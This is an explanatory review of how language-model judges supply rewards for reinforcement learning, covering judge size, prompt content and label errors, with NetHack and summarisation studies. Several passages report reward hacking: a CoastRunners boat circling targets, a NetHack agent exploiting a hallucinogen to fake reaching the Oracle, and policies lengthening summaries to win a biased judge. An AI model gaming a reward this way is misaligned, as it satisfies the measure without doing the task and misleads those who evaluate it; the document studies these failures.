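# How model size and task information in the prompt affect rewards derived from language models

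## How a language model's judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that it collects more reward over time. A policy can control a robot arm or a video game character. It can also be a language model, whose actions are answers and whose reward is a score for each answer. Since about 2022, researchers have often taken the reward from a separate language model, the judge, which reads a description of what the policy did and gives a verdict on it. Judges vary in size, and their prompts vary in how much task information they include, such as the goal, hints, rules or examples. How much a larger judge or a fuller prompt improves the reward depends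 on the steps between the verdict and the trained policy.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The simplest reward pays 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. It is hard to get wrong, but an untrained policy almost never earns it, so the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add partial credit for progress, which is easier to get wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored 20 percent more on average than human players. The score was a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designers wanted. Exploiting a proxy's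 errors is known as reward hacking.

Experienced designers make such mistakes too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent should keep itself fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward did not do the task. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was in itself, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For instance, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is too high, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink.

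### From human comparisons to a model's verdicts

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot define it with a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this ability to train agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, and a neural network learned a reward that fit those choices. The person saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and teaching a new behaviour such as a backflip took about an hour of human time. Developers of chat assistants adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically with tens of thousands of human labels.

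*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. The model was given 182,831 pairs of answers as multiple-choice questions, each with one of 16 written principles for choosing between them. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm.

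A few months later, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used yes-or-no judgements instead of comparisons. GPT-3 was given the user's objective and a description of what the agent had just done, and answered whether the behaviour met the objective. "Yes" became a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. Most later work builds on one of these two designs, and the comparison design has become more common in studies of judge size and prompt content.

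### From a pair to a policy

The comparison version starts with pairs, which for a language-model policy are usually two answers to the same request. For a game, they can be two moments of play. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of the short text messages that the dungeon game NetHack prints when something happens.

The next step is to write the prompt, which contains the task information. The prompt in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) had an introduction with instructions, optional worked examples, the pair to be judged, and a closing phrase to cue the answer. Under the Motif prompt, the judge had to summarise what it knew about NetHack and analyse both messages before choosing.

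The judge's output is then converted into a preference label: the first is better, the second is better, or neither. Motif used a text search to extract the label from the judge's written answer. If the search found no label, Motif asked the judge once more and dropped the pair if that also failed. Lee and colleagues instead used the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens "1" and "2", which yields a soft label such as 60% to 40%. They also ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an option for its position in the prompt.

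The fourth step fits a reward model, often a small network, to the labels, mainly because the judge is too slow to label everything the agent sees. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained NetHack agents for two billion steps at roughly 30,000 steps a second. In the 19 to 20 hours this took, a judge with 8 billion parameters, running on its own graphics processor, labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of what the agent saw. The reward model has to score the rest, including messages that the judge never read.

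Finally, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the fitted reward. In games, the fitted reward is usually an intrinsic reward, which the designer adds to guide learning, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of it and the extrinsic reward that the game gives. For language models, the objective normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents fitting a reward to preferences and then training on it as the usual procedure.

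### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A label ranks two items, but the policy needs a number for each. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives every item a hidden score r and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)).

Christiano and colleagues compare it with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these probabilities match the labels. For each pair the cross-entropy loss is

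loss = −[ w₁ log P(a preferred to b) + w₂ log P(b preferred to a) ],

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 0) if the judge chose a, (0, 1) if it chose b, and (½, ½) if it chose neither. A soft label goes in as it stands, for example (0.6, 0.4).

Suppose a is the message that the agent has picked up a key and b the message that it has walked into a wall. A judge compares them ten times, and its answers vary because its reasoning is sampled. It chooses a seven times, b once, and neither twice. Each "neither" counts as half a vote for each message, so a has 8 votes and b has 2. If both rewards start at 0, the model predicts a 50% chance that a is chosen over b, and the average loss is 0.693 (using natural logarithms). The loss reaches its minimum of 0.500 when the prediction is 80%, which requires r(a) − r(b) = log(8/2) ≈ 1.39.

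Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit these votes exactly as well as 101.39 and 100, because only the difference between the rewards affects the fit. Researchers therefore usually rescale the fitted reward before training on it. The gap also reflects how consistently the judge chose the key, not necessarily how much the key is worth. If all ten votes had gone to the key, the loss would have kept falling as the gap widened, and only regularisation (a penalty on extreme parameters) or the limits of the network would have stopped the gap from growing.

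Motif uses a single "neither" label both for pairs that are equally good and for pairs the judge cannot compare. Christiano and colleagues let people say either that two clips were equally good, which gave the half-and-half target, or that they could not compare them, which removed the pair. Klissarov and colleagues wanted an uncertain judge to be able to decline, since that reduces mistaken labels. But this matters when judges differ in knowledge, because a judge that declines for lack of information about what an object does still pulls the two rewards together, just as a judgement of equality would.

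### Other forms of reward

In what Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, so no separate reward model is needed. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A fitted reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from the ones it learned from. Direct scoring avoids this problem but requires a call to the judge for every answer.

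Kwon and colleagues' method, which asks the language model for a yes-or-no verdict during training, is cruder and takes about as much computation. Zheng and colleagues reduced the computation by storing "helpful" and "unhelpful" labels in a lookup table while the agent played, or by fitting a classifier to them. These labels give the same reward for a few gold pieces as for hundreds, whereas comparisons can rank hundreds higher.

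A reward can be computed from embeddings without asking the model a question. CLIP is a model that maps pictures and text into one vector space, so that a picture is near its description. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the reward as the cosine similarity between the vector for the agent's current view and the vector for a sentence stating the task.

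In the last form, the language model writes a program that computes the reward. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a robot simulator. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the researchers trained a policy on each. They then gave GPT-4 the best function and its training statistics to revise, and repeated the process for five rounds. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The method needs state variables that the program can read and a separate measure of success to pick the best function.

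*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared four of the forms: preferences, direct scores, code and embeddings. The comparison used hard web-page tasks from MiniWob, the word game Wordle, the game NetHack, and simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, seen through a camera. The policies learned only from the language model's reward, with ten runs per condition. Preferences did best overall and were the only form to give a usable reward in all four domains. Direct scores came close on MiniWob but fell well behind on NetHack, and embeddings came last.

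Reward code did well only under special conditions, and its results on MetaWorld happen to vary both the model and the task information. The figures are success rates for code that reads the robot's own position data:

| Model writing the code | Without background on the environment's functions | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 76% |

Here neither the stronger model nor the task information helped much without the other. Preferences from PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model, reached 72% using camera images and no task information.

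The ranking of the forms calls for some caution. For text, the embeddings came from a small sentence encoder and the preferences from Llama 3, so part of the gap may be due to the difference in models. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, also notes that preference methods are more complicated than asking for a reward directly, and that some of the simpler variants tried by Zheng and colleagues did surprisingly well. The more recent *CoRe* (2026) combines generated reward functions with preference labels from a vision-language model.

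### What "better" can mean

If one judge gives a better reward than another, that can mean it has higher label agreement, which is the share of pairs on which it picks the same option as a reference, usually human labels. It can also mean better downstream performance, which is how well the trained policy does on a separate measure of success, or a closer match between the reward and what people want. Formal tests can compare rewards before any policy is trained, but they also require a reference to treat as correct.

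Kwon and colleagues wrote down a "true" reward for each objective, then separately checked GPT-3's verdicts and the trained agents' behaviour against it. The tasks were the Ultimatum Game, in which a player accepts or rejects a proposed split of money; small two-player matrix games; and DealOrNoDeal, a negotiation over books, hats and balls.

| Task | Accuracy of GPT-3's verdicts | Accuracy of the trained agent | Agent trained on the true reward |
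|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the matrix games, a label counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome, but the agent only had to learn one correct outcome, so mediocre labels still produced a good policy. For a "versatile" negotiating style, which forbids making the same proposal twice, a small supervised classifier labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, but the agent trained on it did much worse. The classifier's accuracy came largely from answering "no" 96% of the time, which was usually the correct answer, but an agent can learn little from a reward that is nearly always 0.

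Both accuracy columns use definitions that the researchers wrote. To test the judge on users' own intentions, they asked ten people to choose a negotiating style, or name their own, and to explain their verdicts on three sample negotiations. They trained one agent with those explanations in the prompt and another with the yes and no answers reversed. People rated how well each agent matched the chosen style on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first an average of 3.72 and the second 1.56. An agent trained for the opposite style is easy to beat, though, and ten users are too few to show much about how the judge's accuracy varies between users.

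## The NetHack experiments on model size and prompt information

The claim that rewards improve with a larger language model and a more informative prompt goes back to Motif, a method that turns a language model's preferences over game messages into a reward. In their abstract, Klissarov et al. (ICLR 2024) describe Motif as "scaling well with the LLM size" and with the amount of information in the prompt. The evidence on size comes from three models tested on two tasks, and the evidence on information from two prompts tested on one task.

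### NetHack and its messages

NetHack is a single-player game from 1987. The player explores a dungeon generated anew for each game, fights monsters, gathers equipment and tries to bring back the Amulet of Yendor from the lowest level. Death is permanent, and winning takes tens to hundreds of thousands of moves. The agents in these experiments play only the opening part of the game.

Klissarov and colleagues gave the judge messages that appear on 10 to 20 percent of game screens, such as "You kill the newt!", "The door opens." and "It's solid stone." The judge receives only two of these messages at a time, without a map, a health total or a record of earlier moves. It therefore needs prior knowledge of what an event usually means for a player. Opening a door earns no points, for example, but a judge with knowledge of the game would predict new rooms behind it. A reward for opening doors encourages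 the agent to take a step that tends to lead to progress, and the researchers think this may explain much of Motif's success.

Three of their tasks matter here:

- The score task pays the game's own points.
- The level-3 staircase task pays 50 when the agent reaches the third dungeon level and nothing before that.
- The oracle task pays 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down.

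### From 500,000 pairs to a reward

The messages came from agents trained for a billion steps to maximise the game score. Across ten such runs, the researchers saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, so the roughly ten million observations include both clumsy and competent play. They drew 500,000 random pairs from these observations and used the same pairs in every experiment, so changing the judge or prompt changed only the labels.

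Most experiments used the 70-billion-parameter (70B) chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, as the judge. Before choosing it, the researchers asked it about NetHack, and it described the game accurately. FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. For each pair of messages, Llama 2 then picked the one more likely to mean progress towards the goal of the game, or answered "neither". With most prompts, about 90% of the answers contained a usable label. Pairs of identical messages, which made up 5 to 10% of the total, were automatically labelled "neither".

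A small network that reads a message character by character then learned a score r for each message from these labels. The researchers standardised the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computed the reward from them as

reward = r / N³ if r is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise,

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. Suppose "The door opens." has a standardised score of 2. The first door in a game then earns 2, the second 0.25 and the third about 0.07. However many doors the agent opens, the total stays below 2.41, so it gains far more by making something new happen.

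Both adjustments affect how much a better judge can improve the reward. The median cut removes noise from an imperfect judge, but it also discards the judge's distinctions among bad events. Kicking a kitten and bumping into a wall both earn zero if they fall in the lower half, even if the judge can tell them apart. The count is necessary because, when the researchers removed it, agents got stuck in endless loops. The judge favoured weapons and armour that the agents had no action for using.

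With the 70B judge, agents trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on the sum of the two scored higher still. On the level-3 staircase task, agents without an intrinsic reward never succeeded. The combined reward raised success on the oracle task to about 30%, where no earlier method had made progress without human demonstrations. Each result is an average over ten training runs. The size experiment tests how much of this benefit depends on the judge being large.

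### Three sizes of judge

Klissarov and colleagues relabelled the pairs with the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 chat, using the same prompt. They fitted an intrinsic reward to each set of labels and trained agents on the level-3 staircase task with that reward combined with the extrinsic one. Labels from larger models led to higher success rates. On the oracle task, agents trained with the 70B model's labels succeeded much more consistently than agents trained with labels from either smaller model.

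The staircase task is better evidence than the oracle task. Most successes on the oracle task came from an exploit in which the agent ate a hallucinogen and mistook another monster for the Oracle, so the 70B judge's advantage there was a higher measured success rate rather than better play. The staircase task has no known exploit of this kind.

The researchers expected larger models to do better because they know more about NetHack and have more common sense. The experiment is consistent with that, but it measures only the trained policy, and a small judge could do worse for other reasons. It may fail more often to answer in the required format, which leaves fewer labels. The judge also saw each pair in only one order, so any bias towards the first or second position would add noise to the ranking. Klissarov and colleagues released all three judges' labels for the same pairs, so anyone could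 check part of this by counting how often the 7B and 13B judges disagree with the 70B judge, and on which messages.

The researchers also ran a control without a judge, giving every message a value of 1 in place of the judge's score. The control agent made no meaningful progress on the oracle task, so the bonus for new messages alone does not explain the 70B result there. They reported this control for the score, level-4 staircase and oracle tasks, but not for the level-3 task on which they compared model sizes. The results therefore don't show how much of the 7B judge's success on the level-3 task came from its scores and how much came from the bonus for new messages.

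The researchers estimate that labelling 100,000 pairs takes about 32 hours of graphics-processor time with the 7B model, 40 with the 13B and 72 with the 70B. The 70B model has ten times the parameters of the 7B but needs only a little over twice the computing time, and labelling happens only once, before the agent starts training. The full 500,000 pairs may not be necessary. In a separate test, performance dropped only slightly when the researchers cut the dataset to about 100,000 pairs, but it collapsed at a few tens of thousands. (The cuts also removed the highest-scoring games, or those at both extremes, so the smaller datasets differed in content as well as size.) If 100,000 labels are enough, it makes more sense to spend extra computing time on improving the labels than on adding more.

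The published evidence for the size result is a set of plots without a table of success rates. The paper gives the number of training runs for the main results (ten) and for the steering experiments described below (five), but not for the size comparison. The released training curves are sorted by task and cover Motif and its baselines over several runs, but their description does not mention the smaller judges. Three sizes from one model family, tested on one game, can show the direction of the effect but are too few to show how fast performance grows with size or where it levels off.

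### One added sentence

The experiment on prompt information used the 70B judge throughout and varied one sentence of the prompt. The fuller prompt included the instruction to "Prefer agents that maximize the score in the game", followed by three examples: killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs. The "zero-knowledge" prompt omitted this sentence. The agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone, and the score served only to measure their performance.

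Agents trained with the zero-knowledge prompt already played well, and adding the extra sentence raised their score significantly. As with model size, the result is shown in a plot, and the number of runs is not stated. The prompt's phrasing is unlikely to explain the gain, because rewording the prompt without changing its content made no significant difference on the score task, although it did change how agents behaved on the oracle task.

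It is less clear what the sentence added. The researchers present it as prior knowledge about NetHack, and its examples are hints about constructive play. But the sentence also names the measure they would use to evaluate the agents, and its examples are the events for which the game awards points. Without the sentence, the judge had little basis for favouring points. When the researchers asked Llama 2 about the aim of the game, its answer described retrieving the Amulet and did not mention the score. The extra sentence therefore changed the criterion the judge applied as well as the information it had, and some of the improvement may come from training the agent towards the measure used to evaluate it.

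A third prompt could have separated the two effects by asking for a high score without explaining what raises it. If it did as well as the full sentence, the information about how scoring works was already in the model, and the prompt only had to supply the goal. None of the five versions of the instruction in the released labels does this. The labels from the 7B and 13B judges exist only for the prompt with the hint, and the zero-knowledge labels come only from the 70B judge. The experiments therefore do not test whether a hint helps a small judge more than a large one, which seems plausible because a large model can supply the same facts from memory.

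"Zero-knowledge" is also a relative term, because the prompt still included the game's name, an instruction to recall its goal, and a description of the judge's role as evaluating good play and progress. Language models are trained on a lot of text about NetHack, so the name alone provides much of the task information. The pairs provided some as well, since they came from agents trained on the score. Zheng and colleagues object that using such agents assumes access to the kind of dense reward that an intrinsic reward is supposed to replace.

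### A judge that cannot infer the goal

The name of the environment helps only if it implies a goal. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) uses a rebuilt version of Motif as a baseline in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. Each episode has a mission, such as going to a certain object or picking up a key, but the judge was not given it. The judge, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, a newer model trained to reason at length, compared 5,000 pairs of short descriptions listing the objects in view, their distances and the action taken.

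The reward model fitted to these labels predicted held-out labels with 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance. The judge's written answers show why. In 78.8% of them, it referred to a "goal", a "mission" or a specific task, although its prompt contained none. In one pair with identical surroundings, the agent did nothing in one case and picked up the object in front of it in the other. The judge preferred doing nothing because picking things up was unnecessary for a "goto task", which it had made up. If the mission had been to pick up an object, this label could have favored the wrong action.

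In NetHack, a similar omission lowered the score somewhat, but the reward was still useful. This is because most NetHack players want roughly the same things, whereas in BabyAI the mission determines whether an action is right or wrong. A larger judge model cannot make up for a missing mission, because general knowledge does not include which key the agent was supposed to fetch.

The set-up may partly explain the size of the failure. The experiment used 5,000 pairs, a hundredth of the number in the original Motif experiments and well below the point at which Motif broke down on NetHack, although a small grid world should need fewer. Dai and colleagues also had less reason to tune Motif, since they included it as a comparison for their own rival method. A run with the same judge and pairs but with the mission in the prompt would show how much the missing information affected accuracy.

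### Steering the agent through the prompt

If the prompt can set the judge's goal, different prompts should produce different agents. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by replacing the hint with one of three other instructions. Each instruction named a goal and listed things the judge should never prefer. They compared the resulting agents with agents from the zero-knowledge prompt, over five training runs.

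| Instruction to the judge | Never prefer | Measured change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | Combat, other ways of scoring, or descending | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon | Combat or collecting gold | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Engage in combat | Collecting gold or descending | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

These are the only results on prompt content in the study with exact figures, and all three intervals exclude zero. They are stronger evidence than the hint experiment that the prompt's content affects the policy, since each instruction moved a different measure in the intended direction. They show that a prompt can redirect an agent, but not that more information makes a reward better, because collecting twice as much gold is an improvement only if the user wanted gold.

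The gain in descents is small compared with the other two. One likely reason is that "You descend the stairs." is already among the top messages under the default prompt. To see what each instruction changed, the researchers listed the messages that rose furthest in the ranking compared with the zero-knowledge prompt. For the descending agent, the ten listed messages were mostly about exploration, such as "The door resists!" and "You find a hidden door.", and none concerned stairs. The instruction probably did little to raise the ranking of descending itself, and worked mainly by raising the ranking of events that might lead to it.

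The list for the combat instruction contains "You hit the newt.", "The goblin hits!" and the game's request to confirm an attack on the player's own little dog. Under the default prompt, messages about harming a pet ranked among the lowest. The combat instruction did not exclude the pet, and the judge applied it to any target. The researchers found this problem only by reading the messages that the new reward favoured, since a count of kills does not reveal it.

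Steering also becomes harder as the request becomes more specific. In *MaestroMotif*, a successor to Motif, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to train separate skills, such as descending, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. In early trials, messages alone gave the judge too little context to form distinct preferences for each skill, so they added the character's dungeon level and experience level and a summary of what had changed over the last 100 steps. These additions describe the situation rather than the task, and a clearer instruction would not have replaced them. Their plot of performance against model size concerns the model that writes code to combine the skills, so it is not evidence about judges.

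The same study also trained a separate agent with the original Motif for each of several harder tasks, using a description of the task. Motif reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 9% of games. MaestroMotif reached them in 46% by breaking the task into skills, without further training for the individual task. The rates for Motif and MaestroMotif were 2% and 29% for Delphi, the Oracle's home, and 0% and 7.2% for Minetown, a settlement inside the Mines. For a long task, even a precise description and a capable language model may produce a reward that the learning algorithm cannot use.

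### A newer and smaller judge

The size result dates from 2023, and language models of a given size have since become much better. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the result still held when they built ONI, a system that labels messages while the agent plays. They reran Motif from its published code, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as judges. Over five runs per judge, they found no significant difference on either the score task or the oracle task. They concluded that the 8B model was good enough to judge messages on these tasks and used it from then on.

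The two studies conflict most directly on the oracle task, where only the largest Llama 2 judge had been consistently successful. Plausibly, the task requires a certain level of competence from the judge, and more competence than that helps little. A judge has to rank killing a newt above bumping into rock and treat a staircase as worth finding. Perhaps only the 70B model in the Llama 2 family could do this reliably, whereas by Llama 3.1 the 8B model could too. If so, size mattered because larger models were more competent, and a larger judge stops helping once a smaller one can judge the messages easily.

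The null result does not rule out a real difference, because five runs may be too few to detect one, especially on the oracle task, where success depends on whether a run discovers a rare strategy. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the level-3 staircase comparison. They also used the prompt with the hint, so the two Llama 3.1 judges may differ more when they must infer the goal without it.

Zheng and colleagues also did not compare the new 8B judge with the old 70B one. ONI's best variant matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where it still performed well, but this was a comparison of two methods, and the team had by then adopted the 8B model to save computation. Scores from the 2023 study can't be used to compare the judges either, because Zheng and colleagues gave their agents extra commands, such as drinking potions and casting spells. Their results therefore make it reasonable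 to infer, but do not show, that a newer 8B model does the job of Llama 2 70B.

Other choices mattered more in their experiments than the size of the judge, including which messages the judge compared. When ONI's version of the preference method drew pairs from a list that contained each message only once, the agent failed to learn. It succeeded when the list kept repeated messages in proportion to how often they occurred. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the list without repeats gave too little weight to very common messages, especially the blank one, whose reward the agent receives constantly.

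Their most telling comparison used no judge. The reward was the cosine similarity between the summed word vectors of each message and those of Motif's hint sentence, divided by the same cubed count. This crude measure of shared vocabulary closely tracked or matched both Motif and ONI on the standard tasks, but without the count it failed completely on all three tasks where they tried it. In the early game, similarity to a sentence that mentions monsters, gold and stairs, combined with a bonus for new events, seems to work well enough that a language model of any size has little room to improve on it.

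The word vectors failed when the instructions became more demanding. Zheng and colleagues trained one agent to collect gold without fighting and another to fight without collecting gold. Both goals mention gold and monsters, and the word-vector reward produced two agents that behaved almost identically. With the 8B judge, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat. Instructions with exclusions like these would test judge size better than the standard tasks, but the released Llama 2 labels for them come only from the 70B model. Zheng and colleagues also compared their two judges only on the score and oracle tasks.

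## Model size and the accuracy of preference labels

The NetHack experiments compared judges through the agents trained on their labels, which shows little about where a small judge makes mistakes. A more direct test is to give judges of several sizes the same pairs and compare how often their labels match people's.

### A test with three sizes of PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on summaries of Reddit posts. The human labels came from a public OpenAI dataset of 92,000 comparisons, in which a person read a post and two summaries and marked the better one. The researchers drew a sample and kept only the pairs where the person was highly confident, which left 3,000 to 4,000. They then had three sizes of PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time, choose the better summary in each pair. They gave each model a detailed definition of a good summary and had it write out its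 reasoning before choosing.

| Judge | Label agreement | Chose the same position after a swap | Position chosen in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |

Random guessing would reach 50% agreement. Agreement rose 11 points from XS to S and another 4 from S to L. Lee and colleagues identify the models only by these size names, so readers can't calculate the improvement per parameter. Excluding uncertain human labels probably raised all three figures, since people tend to be confident about easy pairs. The models were also tested with the prompt that had worked best for L, and the smaller ones might have done better with another.

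### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured it by swapping the order of the two summaries and checking whether the judge chose the same position again. A judge that decides by content would choose the same summary both times, so its chosen position would change. The XS model chose the same position both times on more than half the pairs.

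Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, helps only partly. Suppose a small judge gives summary A a 10% chance of being better when A comes first, and an 80% chance when A comes second. The average is 45%, so the label leans slightly towards summary B. Averaging cancels the bias towards the second position, but the remaining preference is weak because the judge's answers depended little on the summaries' content.

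Position bias could explain most of the gap between XS and S. If the averaged label is right only half the time on pairs where a judge stuck to one position, the XS model must have been right on about 79% of its other pairs to reach 62.7% overall. The same calculation gives 80% for S and 84% for L. The XS figure somewhat overstates its accuracy relative to the others, because its other pairs were only 44% of the total and probably the easiest ones. But much of its low agreement seems to come from the pairs where it stuck to one position.

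The smallest current models still tend to choose an answer by its position. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judge models to compare answers on single qualities such as clarity. The two smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, picked the second answer about 80% of the time, even when the order of the answers was swapped.

### What label errors do to the fitted reward

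In the earlier example of the key and the wall, the gap between the two fitted rewards was the logarithm of the ratio of their votes. The same result shows what random mistakes do. Suppose one summary really is better, and each label on the pair is right with probability p, independently of the others. With many labels, the better summary gets a share p of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

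r(better) − r(worse) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The three PaLM 2 judges have p of 0.627, 0.738 and 0.780, which give reward gaps of about 0.52, 1.04 and 1.27. The weakest judge produces less than half the gap of the strongest, but the better summary still gets the higher reward, as it does for any p above one half. Rescaling the reward before training corrects the difference if all gaps shrink by the same factor. Getting the order right reliably still takes more labels with a weak judge. The majority of 7 independent labels is right about 95% of the time when p is 0.78, but matching that reliability takes about 40 labels when p is 0.627.

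It is a simplification to apply an average agreement to each pair. An agreement of 78% could mean that the judge has a 78% chance of being right on every pair. It could also mean that the judge is always right on 56% of pairs and guesses on the rest, which would produce large gaps on the easy pairs and none on the hard ones. Or the judge could be always right on 78% and always wrong on 22%, in which case a reward that fitted the labels would rank more than a fifth of the pairs the wrong way round. (With three or more summaries, the fitted gap can't even be the same for every pair, because the gap between the best and the worst is the sum of the gaps in between.)

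Consistently wrong labels usually have a common cause, such as a judge's preference for longer text. This systematic error does not average out. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good summaries 70% of the time, the reward model learns a bonus of about 0.85 for the longer one. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that bonus more precise, and the policy can then get more reward by writing longer summaries.

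Lee and colleagues' results show signs of both random and repeated errors. Reward models fitted to the labels of the XS and L judges agreed with held-out human labels on 66.4% and 74.2% of pairs, respectively. That gap is about 8 points, compared with 15 points for the judges' own labels. We would expect a smaller gap if some of the XS model's errors are random and cancel out over many pairs, although the two comparisons used different sets of pairs. Another of their experiments suggests that some errors repeat. They sampled several lines of reasoning for each pair and averaged the verdicts, but using 16 samples instead of 4 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points. If the mistakes had been independent across samples, 16 samples should have done clearly better.

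*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found systematic errors in preference labels from GPT-3.5. People checked 500 labelled pairs in each of the main categories of question. The labels were right for 78% of pairs on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. For problems with a correct answer, GPT-3.5 tended to score detailed and stylish answers higher and gave too little weight to correctness. Human evaluators preferred the policy's answers more often after it was trained on these labels, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points.

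Human labels can have the same bias as the judge's labels, in which case agreement between them does not reveal it. In Lee and colleagues' study, the starting policy's summaries averaged 132 characters. The average rose to 164 after training on the judge's labels and to 161 after training on human labels.

### Accuracy by size in current judges

Cao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2026. Each judge labelled the same 11,765 pairs from 17 public datasets, whose reference labels came from people, AI systems or benchmark rules.

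| Qwen3.5 model (total parameters) | Agreement with reference labels |
|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 47.9% |
| 2 billion | 59.3% |
| 4 billion | 63.8% |
| 9 billion | 66.7% |
| 27 billion | 70.8% |
| 122 billion | 69.0% |
| 397 billion | 69.1% |

The smallest model's agreement is below 50% partly because answers without a readable verdict count as errors. Agreement rises steadily with model size up to 27 billion parameters, then levels off. Cao and colleagues had used the 27B model to screen the pairs, which may have favoured it and may explain part of the plateau. The two largest models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (10 and 17 billion here). The 27B model uses all of its parameters, so it uses the most per token of the three.

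The reference labels may also limit agreement. Cao and colleagues asked the judges to compare the answers on 87 separate qualities. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of these comparisons, counting only those where each judge's verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. They often differed in how much weight they gave to each quality. The datasets also weight qualities differently, and wordier answers tend to win in one and lose in another. A judge cannot infer a dataset's standard from general ability alone. When the researchers kept every judge's verdicts on the qualities and refitted only the weights to each dataset, average agreement with the labels over the 21 judges rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, a larger gain than Qwen3.5 made between 9 and 27 billion parameters. Ability probably matters more for factual accuracy, where judges that chose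 different winners agreed only 64% of the time.

On an easier task, accuracy levels off at a smaller size. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave judges a question, its correct answer and a model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. With one-word verdicts, the older Qwen3 models reached 67.9% accuracy at 0.6 billion parameters, 84.1% at 1.7 billion, 87.6% at 4 billion and only 89.5% at 14 billion. Checking a solution against a given answer presumably takes less ability than working out the answer.

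These judges had no special training in judging. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, instead trained reward models from four sizes of Qwen3 on the same 26 million preference pairs and tested them on several benchmarks. One was *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Another benchmark, JudgeBench, uses pairs of answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A third, RM-Bench, varies the style of the answers, so that the more elaborately styled answer is correct in easy pairs and wrong in hard pairs.

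| Size of reward model | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 67.6 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 68.3 | 72.9 | 93.0 | 59.7 |
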